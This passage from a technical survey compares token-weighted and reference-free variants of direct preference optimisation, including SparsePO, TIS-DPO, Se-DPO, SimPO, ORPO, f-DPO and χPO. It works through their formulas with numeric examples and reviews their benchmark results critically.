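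The next experiments used Pythia 1.4B, trained on Anthropic HH, and StarCoder-1B, a code model, trained on programming problems. The table shows the average score on the Open LLM Leaderboard's general-ability tests, the share of HumanEval problems solved in one attempt, and the share of MBPP problems solved at least once in 100 attempts.

| Method | Leaderboard average | HumanEval, 1 attempt | MBPP, 100 attempts |
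|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.22 | 12.22 | 59.60 |
| DPO | 5.74 | 14.61 | 62.40 |
| TDPO1 | 5.71 | 14.46 | 61.60 |
| TDPO2 | 5.32 | 13.30 | 62.00 |
| MaPO | 6.45 | 14.12 | 62.20 |
| SparsePO, shared mask | 6.65 | 14.15 | 64.80 |
| SparsePO, separate masks | 6.25 | 14.39 | 62.00 |

Every method lowered the leaderboard average, and the masked methods lowered it least. However, these tests measure how much general ability the model kept, rather than the helpfulness and harmlessness that the training data were about. SparsePO also used half the baselines' learning rate, which could by itself preserve more of the starting model. Nearly all of its lead over DPO came from a multi-step reasoning test and an instruction-following test.

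On code, DPO had the best HumanEval score. SparsePO's gain at 100 attempts on MBPP may reflect more varied programs. Christopoulou and colleagues suggest that masks help less with code because almost every token of a program has to be right. They also trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to summarise Reddit posts. At similar diversity, SparsePO's summaries were closer to the reference summaries than the baselines' were, but they scored lower on a measure that combines diversity with faithfulness to the post.

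They conclude that restricting divergence, whether over responses or at each token, keeps a model near its starting distribution but doesn't guarantee higher rewards or better task performance. They think uniform control can even do harm when the goal is complex, such as helpfulness. The TDPO results in the table fit this view.

It is less clear that the masks find the right tokens. In a test with Pythia 410M, the learned mask averaged 8.14 on the leaderboard and a mask of random numbers averaged 7.51. But the learned mask's score ranged from 7.46 to 8.14 when only the strength of the regularisation on it changed, so the random mask's score fell within that range.

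### Weights from models trained beforehand

#### TIS-DPO

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, estimate each token's reward by comparing two models, π⁺ and π⁻, that lean towards good and bad answers. The weight of a token is

w_t = exp( μ · clamp( log[ π⁺(y_t | s_t) / π⁻(y_t | s_t) ] ) )

where μ is 1 for chosen responses and −1 for rejected ones, and the clamp keeps the logarithm between −0.5 and 1.5. Chosen tokens therefore have weights between 0.61 and 4.48, and rejected tokens between 0.22 and 1.65. In a chosen response, tokens that π⁺ favours count more. In a rejected response, they count less.

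The name stands for token-level importance sampling. Liu and colleagues imagine an ideal dataset in which every token has the same expected reward, so weighting all tokens equally would be correct. They then weight the tokens in the real dataset to approximate the ideal one.

TIS-DPO built its two models in three ways: by giving one model opposite prompts, by fine-tuning on chosen and on rejected responses, and by running DPO once normally and once with the labels swapped. The experiments then trained Llama 2 7B on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and used an automatic classifier to measure the share of safe answers. DPO scored 74.4% and TDPO 75.9%. TIS-DPO scored 75.9% with prompted models, 89.6% with fine-tuned models and 96.7% with DPO-trained models.

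The full loss also contains a weighted sequential KL, with the same reversed sign and direction as in *SparsePO*. Removing this term lowered the best score only from 96.7% to 95.3%, whereas setting every weight to 1 lowered the score to 74.9% and using random weights lowered it to 21%. Almost all of the benefit therefore comes from weighting the log-ratios, and developers could leave out the full-vocabulary KL with little loss in quality.

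#### TGDPO

Zhu and colleagues take their signal from a model already trained with DPO. With r̂ for β times that model's log-ratio on a token, TGDPO multiplies the token's log-ratio in the new loss by

1 + α · r̂ in a chosen response

1 − α · r̂ in a rejected response

If DPO training raised the probability of a token in a rejected response, TGDPO treats the token as probably good and lowers its probability less.

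With Llama 3 8B Instruct and preference labels from PairRM, a model that ranks answers, TGDPO had a win rate of 43.9% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 41.7% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult technical questions, TGDPO's win rate was 34.3% and DPO's was 30.4%. When Zhu and colleagues trained with each method until the loss stopped falling, DPO's win rates dropped to 30.7% and 17.9%, while TGDPO's stayed the same.

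However, the weights barely differ from 1 under the printed formula. For example, if α = 0.5 and a DPO model trained with β = 0.01 made a token eight times as likely (a log-ratio of about 2.1), that token's weight in a chosen response would be 1.01. Such small adjustments seem unlikely to explain so large a difference in stability, so other differences in the training set-up may have contributed.

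#### AlignDistil

Rather than reweight a preference loss, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AlignDistil*, train the policy to imitate an artificial teacher. They first run DPO twice, once normally and once with the labels swapped. At each position, the teacher's logits are

z_DPO + α_t · ( z_DPO − z_reverse )

The teacher amplifies the differences between the normal DPO model and the reversed one. The factor α_t grows with the total variation distance between the two models' next-token distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their token probabilities.

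Suppose the normal model gives "blue", "grey" and "green" probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the reversed model gives them 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The distance between them is 0.4. If the scaling makes α_t equal to 1, the teacher's probabilities are 0.91, 0.07 and 0.01. Where the two models give similar probabilities, α_t is close to zero and the teacher is nearly the same as the normal DPO model.

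This corresponds to a KL coefficient of β_t = β_0/α_t, where β_0 is the coefficient from the DPO runs. Here a smaller β_t lets the policy move further, because the two DPO models provide a reward for every token in the vocabulary. The policy then minimises the per-token reverse KL from the teacher, either on its own samples or on the dataset's chosen responses.

Zhang and colleagues trained two 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models on UltraFeedback. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, judged by another Qwen model.

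| Method | Qwen2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.10 | 12.57 |
| DPO | 6.42 | 14.35 |
| DPO, β = 0.01 | 10.72 | 14.09 |
| TDPO1 | 6.58 | 13.19 |
| TDPO2 | 3.59 | 13.64 |
| AlignDistil, offline | 11.79 | 21.16 |
| AlignDistil, on-policy | 12.93 | 19.45 |

TDPO2 barely improved Qwen2 over the starting model, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that TDPO2's KL constraint may limit small models. Lowering β was enough for DPO to achieve most of AlignDistil's gain on Qwen2, but none of it on Qwen2.5.

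### Se-DPO: weights that change during training

TIS-DPO and TGDPO fix their weights before the main training run. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, argue that these weights become outdated because the tokens with the largest log-ratios change as DPO proceeds. They followed 200 examples through a DPO run of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Of the 20% of tokens with the largest log-ratios early on, only 56% were still in the top 20% at the end. Some turnover is inevitable, since all log-ratios start at zero and their first rankings are mostly noise.

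Se-DPO multiplies each token's log-ratio in the margin by a credit, c_t. To decide what the credit should be, Zhao and colleagues treat the log-ratio as a noisy measurement of the token's true reward. They look for the credits that minimise the variance of the weighted sum while holding the total credited reward constant, and obtain

c_t proportional to |reward_t| / (noise variance_t)

For example, if one token has a reward of 2 and a noise variance of 1, and another has a reward of 1 and a variance of 2, the first gets four times as much credit as the second.

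Neither quantity can be observed directly, so the current size of the log-ratio stands in for the reward, and the entropy of the reference model's next-token distribution stands in for the noise. The researchers measured a rank correlation of 0.86 between this entropy and how much a token's log-ratio varied across the later checkpoints. A 65-parameter network, trained along with the policy, turns the two numbers into a credit. Se-DPO then rescales the credits to average 1 within each response. Otherwise, once the margins were positive, the network could lower the loss by enlarging every credit.

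Zhao and colleagues define the credit as β/β_t, so a smaller β_t means more weight. Substituting their reward formula into the margin gives β_t/β instead. The loss still serves their purpose, because training moves tokens further when they have more credit, but the loss doesn't follow from the objective they start with. It also omits the log Z terms, as they acknowledge, and they call it an approximation.

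Unlike TGDPO, Se-DPO ignores the sign of the log-ratio. If the policy has made a token in the chosen response much less likely, that token can receive a high credit, and training then pushes its probability back up more strongly.

#### Results

The researchers trained three instruction-tuned models on about 60,000 pairs each. Every model wrote five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and PairRM or another scoring model, ArmoRM, picked the best and worst. Each cell shows the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, then on Arena-Hard. "Frozen credit" is a version of Se-DPO that computes the credits only once.

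| Model and labels | DPO | Frozen credit | TGDPO | Se-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, PairRM | 41.7 / 30.4 | 42.3 / 31.2 | 43.9 / 34.3 | 47.2 / 42.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, ArmoRM | 40.8 / 36.2 | 41.2 / 38.3 | 42.5 / 40.5 | 50.6 / 43.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ArmoRM | 29.6 / 23.2 | 30.1 / 23.8 | 35.8 / 25.4 | 34.2 / 28.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ArmoRM | 40.8 / 26.4 | 41.2 / 27.3 | 43.0 / 30.7 | 44.4 / 29.6 |

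Zhao and colleagues didn't test TDPO. Their scores for DPO and TGDPO are identical to the ones Zhu and colleagues published, which suggests they reused those scores. Differences in set-up between the two groups could therefore account for part of the gain.

The frozen version is also a weak test of the claim that credits must evolve, because it fixes the credits about 4% of the way through training, when the log-ratios are still close to zero. A fairer comparison would use fixed credits taken from a finished run.

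Longer answers don't explain Se-DPO's improvement over DPO. With ArmoRM labels, Se-DPO made Llama 3 8B's answers about 20% longer than DPO's, but its length-controlled win rate was 47.4%, compared with 38.2% for DPO. On MT-Bench, however, the same model scored 6.9, below both DPO (8.2) and the original model (7.9). The PairRM version scored above 9 for writing and role-play but only 3.9 for mathematics and 4.6 for coding.

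Results also depend on when training starts using the credits. Se-DPO warms up with ordinary DPO for the first 4% of steps. Without the warm-up, the Arena-Hard score of Llama 3.2 3B fell from 28.8 to 22.1, and with a 20% warm-up it was 22.8, both below DPO's 23.2. A 50% warm-up gave 25.2. The scores don't follow a smooth trend, so they may vary considerably between runs.

### TLRS-DPO: penalising unusual tokens in rejected responses

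Ji and Wan (2026), in *TLRS-DPO*, leave DPO's uniform β in place and add a penalty on certain tokens of the rejected response. Their concern is a token that the policy has made more likely than the reference model does, even though it occurs in an answer that judges disliked. The method has four steps:

1. It passes each rejected token's log-ratio through a function such as ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. The result is the token's risk score.
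2. It computes the median score, and the median distance of the scores from it.
3. It selects the tokens whose score is at least the median plus κ times that median distance.
4. It adds the average score of the selected tokens to the DPO loss, with a coefficient that grows during training.

Suppose a rejected response has five tokens with log-ratios of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0. The median is 0.2, and the median distance from it is 0.1. With κ = 3 the threshold is 0.2 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the method selects only the last token, and the average over selected tokens is 2.0.

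With ReLU, the selection stops working once most rejected tokens have become less likely, as usually happens in DPO training. If the log-ratios are −0.5, −0.4, −0.1, 0.1 and 2.0, the risk scores are 0, 0, 0, 0.1 and 2.0. The median, the median distance and the threshold are then zero, so every token qualifies and the average falls to 0.42. The penalty still acts only on tokens with positive log-ratios, but less strongly. Softplus, a smooth alternative that the paper also allows, avoids this problem.

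A token in a rejected answer can have a high log-ratio without being bad, because it may belong to a correct fact that the policy has rightly learned to favour from other pairs. TGDPO pushes such a token's probability down less, while TLRS-DPO pushes it down more, even though both use nearly the same signal. Nobody has compared the two methods directly.

Ji and Wan trained Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct on datasets for general chat, safety and mathematics. They repeated each experiment three times but report one set of scores, without separate results for each model. T-REG, one of their baselines, regularises DPO with token rewards that the model generates itself.

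| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Safe answers | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 62.8% | 51.2% | 76.2% | 58.3% |
| TIS-DPO | 70.2% | 59.9% | 82.9% | 63.4% |
| T-REG | 71.0% | 61.3% | 83.6% | 64.1% |
| TLRS-DPO | 73.4% | 64.1% | 86.8% | 67.5% |

The gains over DPO are large on every test, and the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score rose by a similar amount, from 58.7% to 70.6%. The baselines again did not include TDPO.

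When the researchers swapped the labels of 20% of the pairs, TLRS-DPO's AlpacaEval 2 score fell by 2.9 points, while DPO's fell by 8.7. They attribute the smaller drop to the penalty acting on only a few tokens. That explanation is incomplete, because the penalty adds to DPO's loss without weakening it, and on a swapped pair it pushes down tokens in the better answer.

In their component tests on a subset of GSM8K, DPO scored 72.4% and the full method 80.7%. It is also unclear why the version without token-level scoring scored 75.1%, since the penalty can't be computed without those scores and the loss should then reduce to DPO's.

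### Which methods need the full vocabulary

The main difference in cost is whether a method compares whole next-token distributions or only reweights the log-ratios that DPO already computes.

| Method | Source of the token weights | Full-vocabulary KL | Other extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparsePO, MaPO | Reference model's internal states | Yes | Small learned mask (SparsePO only) |
| TIS-DPO | Two contrasting models | Yes, but nearly dispensable | Usually two training runs |
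| AlignDistil | Normal and reversed DPO models | Yes, from a teacher | Two DPO runs |
| TGDPO | Finished DPO model | No | One DPO run |
| Se-DPO | Current log-ratios and reference entropy | No | Tiny network and an entropy |
| TLRS-DPO | Current log-ratios on rejected tokens | No | Medians over each response |

Se-DPO took 103.7 minutes to train Llama 3.2 3B, about 7% longer than DPO's 97.1. Its entropy is a sum over the whole vocabulary but depends only on the frozen reference model, so developers could compute it once and store one number per token. Ji and Wan report that their method used about 5% more GPU time than DPO and converged in 15% fewer steps.

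TGDPO's weights are also fixed and can be stored, so its main extra computation is the earlier DPO run. Teams that have already trained a DPO model can reuse it.

AlignDistil is the hardest to compute efficiently because its loss requires full distributions from the policy and the two DPO models. Processing the vocabulary in tiles would take three passes: one to normalise the two DPO models' probabilities, one to measure the distance between them, and one to compute the KL from the resulting teacher.

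## Changing the constraint or dropping the reference model

Methods other than a per-token KL also change how DPO ties the policy to its starting point. SimPO, ORPO and LMPO remove the reference model from the loss. Others keep it but use a different divergence, update the reference model during training or vary β.

### SimPO

SimPO scores a response by its average log-probability per token instead of its log-ratio. With |y| for the number of tokens in a response, the loss is

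L_SimPO = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) · log π_θ(y_w | x) − (β/|y_l|) · log π_θ(y_l | x) − γ )

The constant γ is a target margin, the amount by which the chosen response's score should exceed the rejected one's. For the base version of Mistral 7B, Meng and colleagues used β = 2 and γ = 1.6. If the average log-probability is −0.8 for the chosen response and −1.0 for the rejected one, the scores differ by 0.4, which is 1.2 short of the target, and the loss is 1.46.

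Meng and colleagues wanted the training score to match the average log-probability that guides generation, when there is no reference model. DPO doesn't ensure this. In almost half of the training pairs that a DPO model's log-ratios ranked correctly, the rejected response had the higher average log-probability.

Rearranging DPO's margin shows what SimPO gives up:

β · [ log π_θ(y_w | x) − log π_θ(y_l | x) ] − β · [ log π_ref(y_w | x) − log π_ref(y_l | x) ]

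The second part stays fixed during training, so it acts as a separate target margin for each pair. SimPO replaces it with the same γ for every pair. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) note in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* that this amounts to using a uniform reference model. Such a model gives every token the same log-probability, which cancels when the scores are averaged over tokens.

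The averaging matters more than the target margin. On AlpacaEval 2, the Mistral model's length-controlled win rate was 21.5% with SimPO, 16.8% with no target margin (γ = 0) and 11.9% without averaging, compared with 15.1% for DPO. Without averaging, the model produced long, repetitive text.

### What keeps SimPO near its starting point

SimPO's loss doesn't include a reference model, and its target margin can require a large gap between the log-probabilities of the two responses. With β = 2 and γ = 1.6, the preferred response's average log-probability must exceed the rejected response's by 0.8 nats per token to reach the target. If both responses are 200 tokens long, the total gap is 160 nats. In DPO with β = 0.1, a margin of 1.6 requires a gap of only 16 nats between the two responses' policy-to-reference log-ratios.

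Meng and colleagues instead credit a small learning rate, preference data that cover many domains and tasks, and the ability of large models to learn from new data without forgetting old knowledge. To check the result, they measured the KL from the reference model on held-out chosen responses, using the base Mistral model at several values of β, including values around its tuned value of 2. They call SimPO's KL "reasonably small", though their text gives no number. Raising β reduced the KL for both SimPO and DPO, but more sharply for DPO. Because the KL was measured on existing responses, it could miss drift on other responses.

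Meng and colleagues saw no collapse with proper tuning, but they warn that a SimPO model could in principle reach a low loss while its answers degenerate. The learning rate mattered a great deal. After users reported that the released Llama 3 models had become worse at mathematics and general knowledge, Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct at three learning rates.

| Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K (mathematics) | MMLU (knowledge) |
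|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

A reference model wouldn't necessarily have prevented the drop in performance. In another test on GSM8K, with five worked examples in the prompt, the original model scored 68.7. It scored 55.7 after SimPO and 54.5 after DPO, which uses a reference model. Adding a supervised loss on the chosen responses to SimPO raised the GSM8K score to 64.1 but lowered the AlpacaEval 2 result from 53.7% to 41.4%. The problem also depends on the model, since Gemma 2 9B kept nearly all of its mathematics and knowledge scores at learning rates up to 10⁻⁶.

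Later evidence suggests that SimPO performs slightly worse than DPO but does not collapse. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compares the two methods on Tulu 3 8B using the same preference data, in which a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model generated the chosen responses and a 1.5-billion-parameter one generated the rejected responses. Over 11 tests, DPO averaged 63.4 and SimPO 62.4, which was still 5.2 points above the starting model. About 70% of the gap came from AlpacaEval 2, where DPO scored 36.1 and SimPO 28.4.

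*A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) is more pessimistic, citing Liu, Liu and Cohan's experiments as evidence that models are prone to severe degeneration without a reference model. That overstates the experiments' results, since the best reference-free Mistral model wrote longer answers but still scored well above its starting point.

### ORPO

ORPO combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in a single stage. Hong and colleagues designed it after fine-tuning a small model on only the chosen responses from Anthropic HH. The rejected responses became more likely too, because supervised training teaches a general style that both kinds of response share. ORPO therefore adds a mild penalty on the rejected response.

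Let P(y | x) be the exponential of a response's average log-probability, which is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The odds are P / (1 − P), and the loss is

L_ORPO = −log P(y_w | x) − λ · log σ( log[ odds(y_w | x) / odds(y_l | x) ] )

Suppose P is 0.5 for the chosen response and 0.4 for the rejected one. The odds are then 1 and 0.67, and their ratio is 1.5. With λ = 0.1, the value used for Mistral 7B, the supervised term raises the chosen response's average log-probability with a strength of 1. The odds-ratio term adds 0.08 to that strength and lowers the rejected response's average log-probability with a strength of 0.067.

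ORPO normally starts from a base model that hasn't learned to follow instructions, so its supervised term ties the policy to the chosen responses rather than to the starting model. Apart from the averaging over length, minimising this term is the same as minimising the forward KL from the distribution of chosen responses to the policy. The term therefore works against DPO's tendency to make chosen responses less likely.

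Anchoring training to data can work better than anchoring it to a poor reference model. When Hong and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B one epoch of supervised training, its answers were too poor to evaluate, and three epochs of DPO from that checkpoint didn't fix the problem. Starting from the same base model, ORPO with λ = 0.2 scored 9.44% on AlpacaEval 2.

However, the supervised loss doesn't have to be part of the preference stage. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and compared length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores. Ordinary ORPO reached 14.8%, while supervised training followed by the odds-ratio term alone reached 24.1%, slightly above DPO's 23.4%. Adding a coefficient β inside the odds-ratio term improved the result further.

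### LMPO

Li, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model*, build on SimPO. Their method, LMPO, aims to shorten answers and to stop the chosen response from becoming less likely. Its loss is

L_LMPO = log( 1 + h · e^(−d) )

where d is the difference between SimPO's two scores minus λ times a variable margin. The constant h does the same job as SimPO's γ, because multiplying e^(−d) by h is equivalent to subtracting log h from d.

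Before standardisation, the variable margin is

m = (1 − p_w) · ( 1 − (p_w − p_l)⁵ )

Here p_w and p_l are the average token probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, adjusted for length. The fifth power keeps the second factor close to 1 in most cases, and it is still 0.97 when p_w exceeds p_l by 0.5. The margin is therefore roughly 1 − p_w, so both the margin and the loss grow as the chosen response becomes less likely. This restraint depends on the chosen response's probability under the model being trained, not under an earlier model.

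The length adjustment raises each average probability to the power (|y_w| + |y_l|) / (2|y|). If the chosen response has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 600, the power for the chosen response is 2, and an average probability of 0.6 becomes 0.36. This makes the margin larger, so LMPO requires more separation when the chosen response is shorter.

In four experiments with Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, LMPO clearly beat SimPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 only once. With the base Mistral model, it scored 20.9% against SimPO's 17.7%, with answers 25% shorter. But Meng and colleagues had reported 21.5% for SimPO in the same setting, so the gap between the two SimPO results is larger than the gap between LMPO and SimPO. On Arena-Hard, LMPO's largest gain over SimPO was with the base Llama model, where it scored 30.1% against 26.9%, but its answers were 27% longer.

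### Other divergences: f-DPO

f-DPO keeps the reference model but replaces the reverse KL from which DPO's loss follows. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, use f-divergences, a family that includes both directions of KL. Let u be the policy's probability for a response divided by the reference model's. An f-divergence is the average of f(u) under the reference model, for some convex function f with f(1) = 0.

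With this penalty in the RLHF objective, the reward becomes

r(x, y) = β · f′(u) + constant

where f′ is the derivative of f. The constant cancels between the two responses, which leaves

L_f-DPO = −log σ( β · f′(u_w) − β · f′(u_l) )

For reverse KL, f′(u) is log u + 1, which gives ordinary DPO. The function f′ is called the link function.

The result holds if the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability and f′ is invertible and undefined at u = 0. The last condition matters because the derivation has an extra term for any response that the best policy never produces, and these terms wouldn't cancel because they differ between responses. If f′ is undefined at zero, the best policy gives every response some probability, so the extra terms vanish. Wang and colleagues also prove that a small divergence limits how much the policy's calibration error (the mismatch between its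 confidence and its accuracy) can differ from the reference model's.

The table shows how much each link changes a response's score when the response's probability falls or rises by a factor of about 20 (a log-ratio of −3 or +3). It also includes χPO, which uses a mixture of divergences.

| Divergence | Link f′(u), up to a constant | Log-ratio −3 | Log-ratio +3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (DPO) | log u | −3.0 | +3.0 |
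| Jensen–Shannon | log( 2u / (1 + u) ) | −2.4 | +0.6 |
| Forward KL | −1/u | −19.1 | +0.95 |
| χ² plus reverse KL (χPO) | u + log u | −3.9 | +22.1 |

Under forward KL, raising the chosen response's probability adds at most β to the margin, so almost all of the margin has to come from lowering the rejected response's probability. With β = 0.1, a log-ratio of about −3 on the rejected response is enough for a margin of 2, whereas DPO would need −20 if the chosen response's probability stayed the same.

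Forward KL preserves variety, but it has reduced quality in the experiments so far. Zeng and colleagues found both effects on Anthropic HH, and the mathematics results at the end of this section also show the loss of quality.

### χ²-preference optimisation

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL is too weak a penalty to prevent over-optimisation. For example, suppose the reference model generates an answer once in 1,000 tries, and the reward model rates it one unit above everything else. With β = 0.1, the best policy under a reverse-KL penalty generates that answer 96% of the time. But a dataset sampled from the reference model would contain very few examples of it, so the high rating could easily be a mistake.

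The χ²-divergence penalises such jumps more heavily because it averages (u − 1)² under the reference model. It can't be used alone in f-DPO because its derivative, 2(u − 1), is defined at zero. Huang and colleagues therefore add reverse KL to half the χ²-divergence, which gives the link u + log u. Their method, χPO, differs from DPO in one line of code. In the example, the best policy under the mixed penalty gives the rare answer only 0.9% of the time. If that answer really is better, giving it so rarely is also a mistake.

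χPO also distinguishes cases that DPO can't. In the earlier example, log-ratios of +3 and 0 and of −2 and −5 both gave a DPO margin of 0.3. The χPO margins are 2.2 and 0.31, so training largely stops in the first case but continues in the second.

The guarantee for χPO depends on how well the reference model covers a policy π. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient:

C = E_{y from π} [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

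The coefficient C is 2 for a policy that always writes an answer with a reference probability of 0.5, and 1,000 if that probability is 1 in 1,000. C equals 1 plus the χ²-divergence, so penalising that divergence keeps the policy within the range the data cover.

Huang and colleagues prove that the number of preference pairs χPO needs to match a given policy grows with that policy's C. For DPO, the number grows with the largest C among the policies that training could produce. χPO can therefore compete with any well-covered policy even if the data cover others badly. The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the reference model generated the responses. The paper also shows that no algorithm can achieve the same guarantee for preferences that no reward function can explain. It shows, too, that adding a supervised loss to DPO isn't enough to achieve χPO's guarantee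 unless the set of possible policies has a convexity property that language models lack.

Neither f-DPO nor χPO needs a sum over the vocabulary, because the ratio u is the exponential of the response's log-ratio, which ordinary DPO already computes. For long responses, u can be extremely large: a log-ratio of 50 gives a u of about 5 × 10²¹. An implementation therefore has to limit the values or risk numerical overflow.

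### Moving the reference model

TR-DPO leaves DPO's loss unchanged but updates the reference model during training. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) describes two versions. A hard update copies the policy's weights into the reference model after a fixed number of steps. A soft update moves the reference model's weights partway towards the policy's, like the moving average that Zhang and Ba used in reinforcement learning.

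In DPO, pairs lose weight in the gradient as their margins grow. A hard update of the reference model sets both log-ratios to zero, which resets the margin to zero and the weight to 0.5, so the policy starts moving again. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) instead attributes the need for updates to a KL penalty that grows until it dominates the loss, but DPO's loss has no such penalty.

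Each update therefore loosens the tie to the original model. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) makes this explicit for a method that trains image-and-text models on increasingly difficult pairs and resets the reference after every stage. If each stage reaches its optimum, the policy after N stages is proportional to

π_0(y | x) · exp( (r_1 + … + r_N) / β )

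where π_0 is the original reference and r_t is the reward learned in stage t. If every stage learned the same reward, the result would match a single run with β/N. Four stages at β = 0.1 would therefore end where one run at β = 0.025 does. A moving reference limits how far the policy goes in each stage, but not the total distance.

### Adapting β

Two methods vary β itself during training. β-DPO sets it for each batch:

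β_batch = β_0 · ( 1 + c · (M − M_0) )

Here M is the batch's average margin, M_0 is a running average from earlier batches and c is a constant. With β_0 = 0.1 and c = 0.6, a batch whose margin is 0.5 above the running average gets β = 0.13. Batches whose responses are harder to tell apart get a smaller β, which lets the policy move further from the reference model.

ε-DPO chooses β for each pair. It estimates whether a slightly larger or smaller β would separate the two responses better, by combining the current logits of the policy and the reference model. This requires the full vocabulary to normalise the combined logits, but no KL.

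α-DPO adapts the target margin instead. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) describes it as a bridge between SimPO (α = 0) and DPO (α = 1), intended to make training less sensitive to β and γ.

### A comparison with the same tuning for most methods

New methods often look better than DPO because their developers tuned them more carefully than the DPO baseline. Gorbatovski and colleagues tried to remove this advantage by training eight methods from the same supervised model on the same preference data, and tuning each with a similar search over at least six values of β and up to four learning rates. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days.

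The methods fall into two types. Pairwise losses, such as DPO's, depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Pointwise losses separately push the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down. In the table, the summaries come from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the Arena-Hard results from Llama 3.1 8B and the mathematics averages from Qwen 2.5 14B.

| Method | Type | Reference model | Summaries: win rate | Arena-Hard | Mathematics |
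|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | | 35.6% | 2.6% | 24.0% |
| DPO | pairwise | yes | 91.2% | 19.0% | 32.8% |
| IPO | pairwise | yes | 91.4% | 19.1% | 32.3% |
| SimPO | pairwise | no | 91.6% | 21.5% | 31.5% |
| ORPO, odds ratio only | pairwise | no | 90.2% | 20.9% | 32.8% |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | yes | 92.6% | 17.3% | 30.8% |
| NCA | pointwise | yes | 91.8% | 15.1% | 30.8% |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | yes | 91.4% | 15.2% | 31.0% |
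| ASFT, odds ratio only | pointwise | no | 87.2% | 13.5% | 30.8% |
| f-DPO, forward KL | pairwise | yes | – | – | 28.4% |

On Arena-Hard and in mathematics, every pairwise method among the main eight beat every pointwise one. If the type of loss made no difference, a split this complete would occur by chance once in 70 times. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste capacity by shifting all the scores for a prompt up or down, which doesn't help to rank its responses.

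Having a reference model made no consistent difference. SimPO and ORPO, which have none, scored slightly higher than DPO and IPO on Arena-Hard, but the confidence intervals, about two points either way, overlap. In mathematics, SimPO scored 1.3 points lower than DPO, mostly because of one test, and ORPO matched DPO.

The methods weren't all tuned equally. SimPO was tried at only one learning rate on Llama 3.1 8B, which makes its top score there more impressive. Forward-KL f-DPO was also tried at only one in the 14-billion-parameter mathematics runs, so its low score might improve with more tuning. But it trailed DPO by a similar amount at 7 billion parameters, where it was tried at two.

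The best β varied widely between tasks. For DPO, it was 0.003 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.05 for the summaries and the larger mathematics model. For SimPO, it ranged from 0.5 for summaries to 20 for mathematics. *ξ-DPO* (2026) criticises SimPO for needing such a broad search and proposes a margin-based loss whose main setting can be calculated before training.

The reference model mattered in two ways. A high β kept the reference-based methods close to the starting model, but the odds-ratio methods had a KL clearly above zero even at high β. DPO and IPO also did better than most other methods when the starting model had seen only 1–5% of the supervised data. With 10% or more, all methods came close to their full scores.
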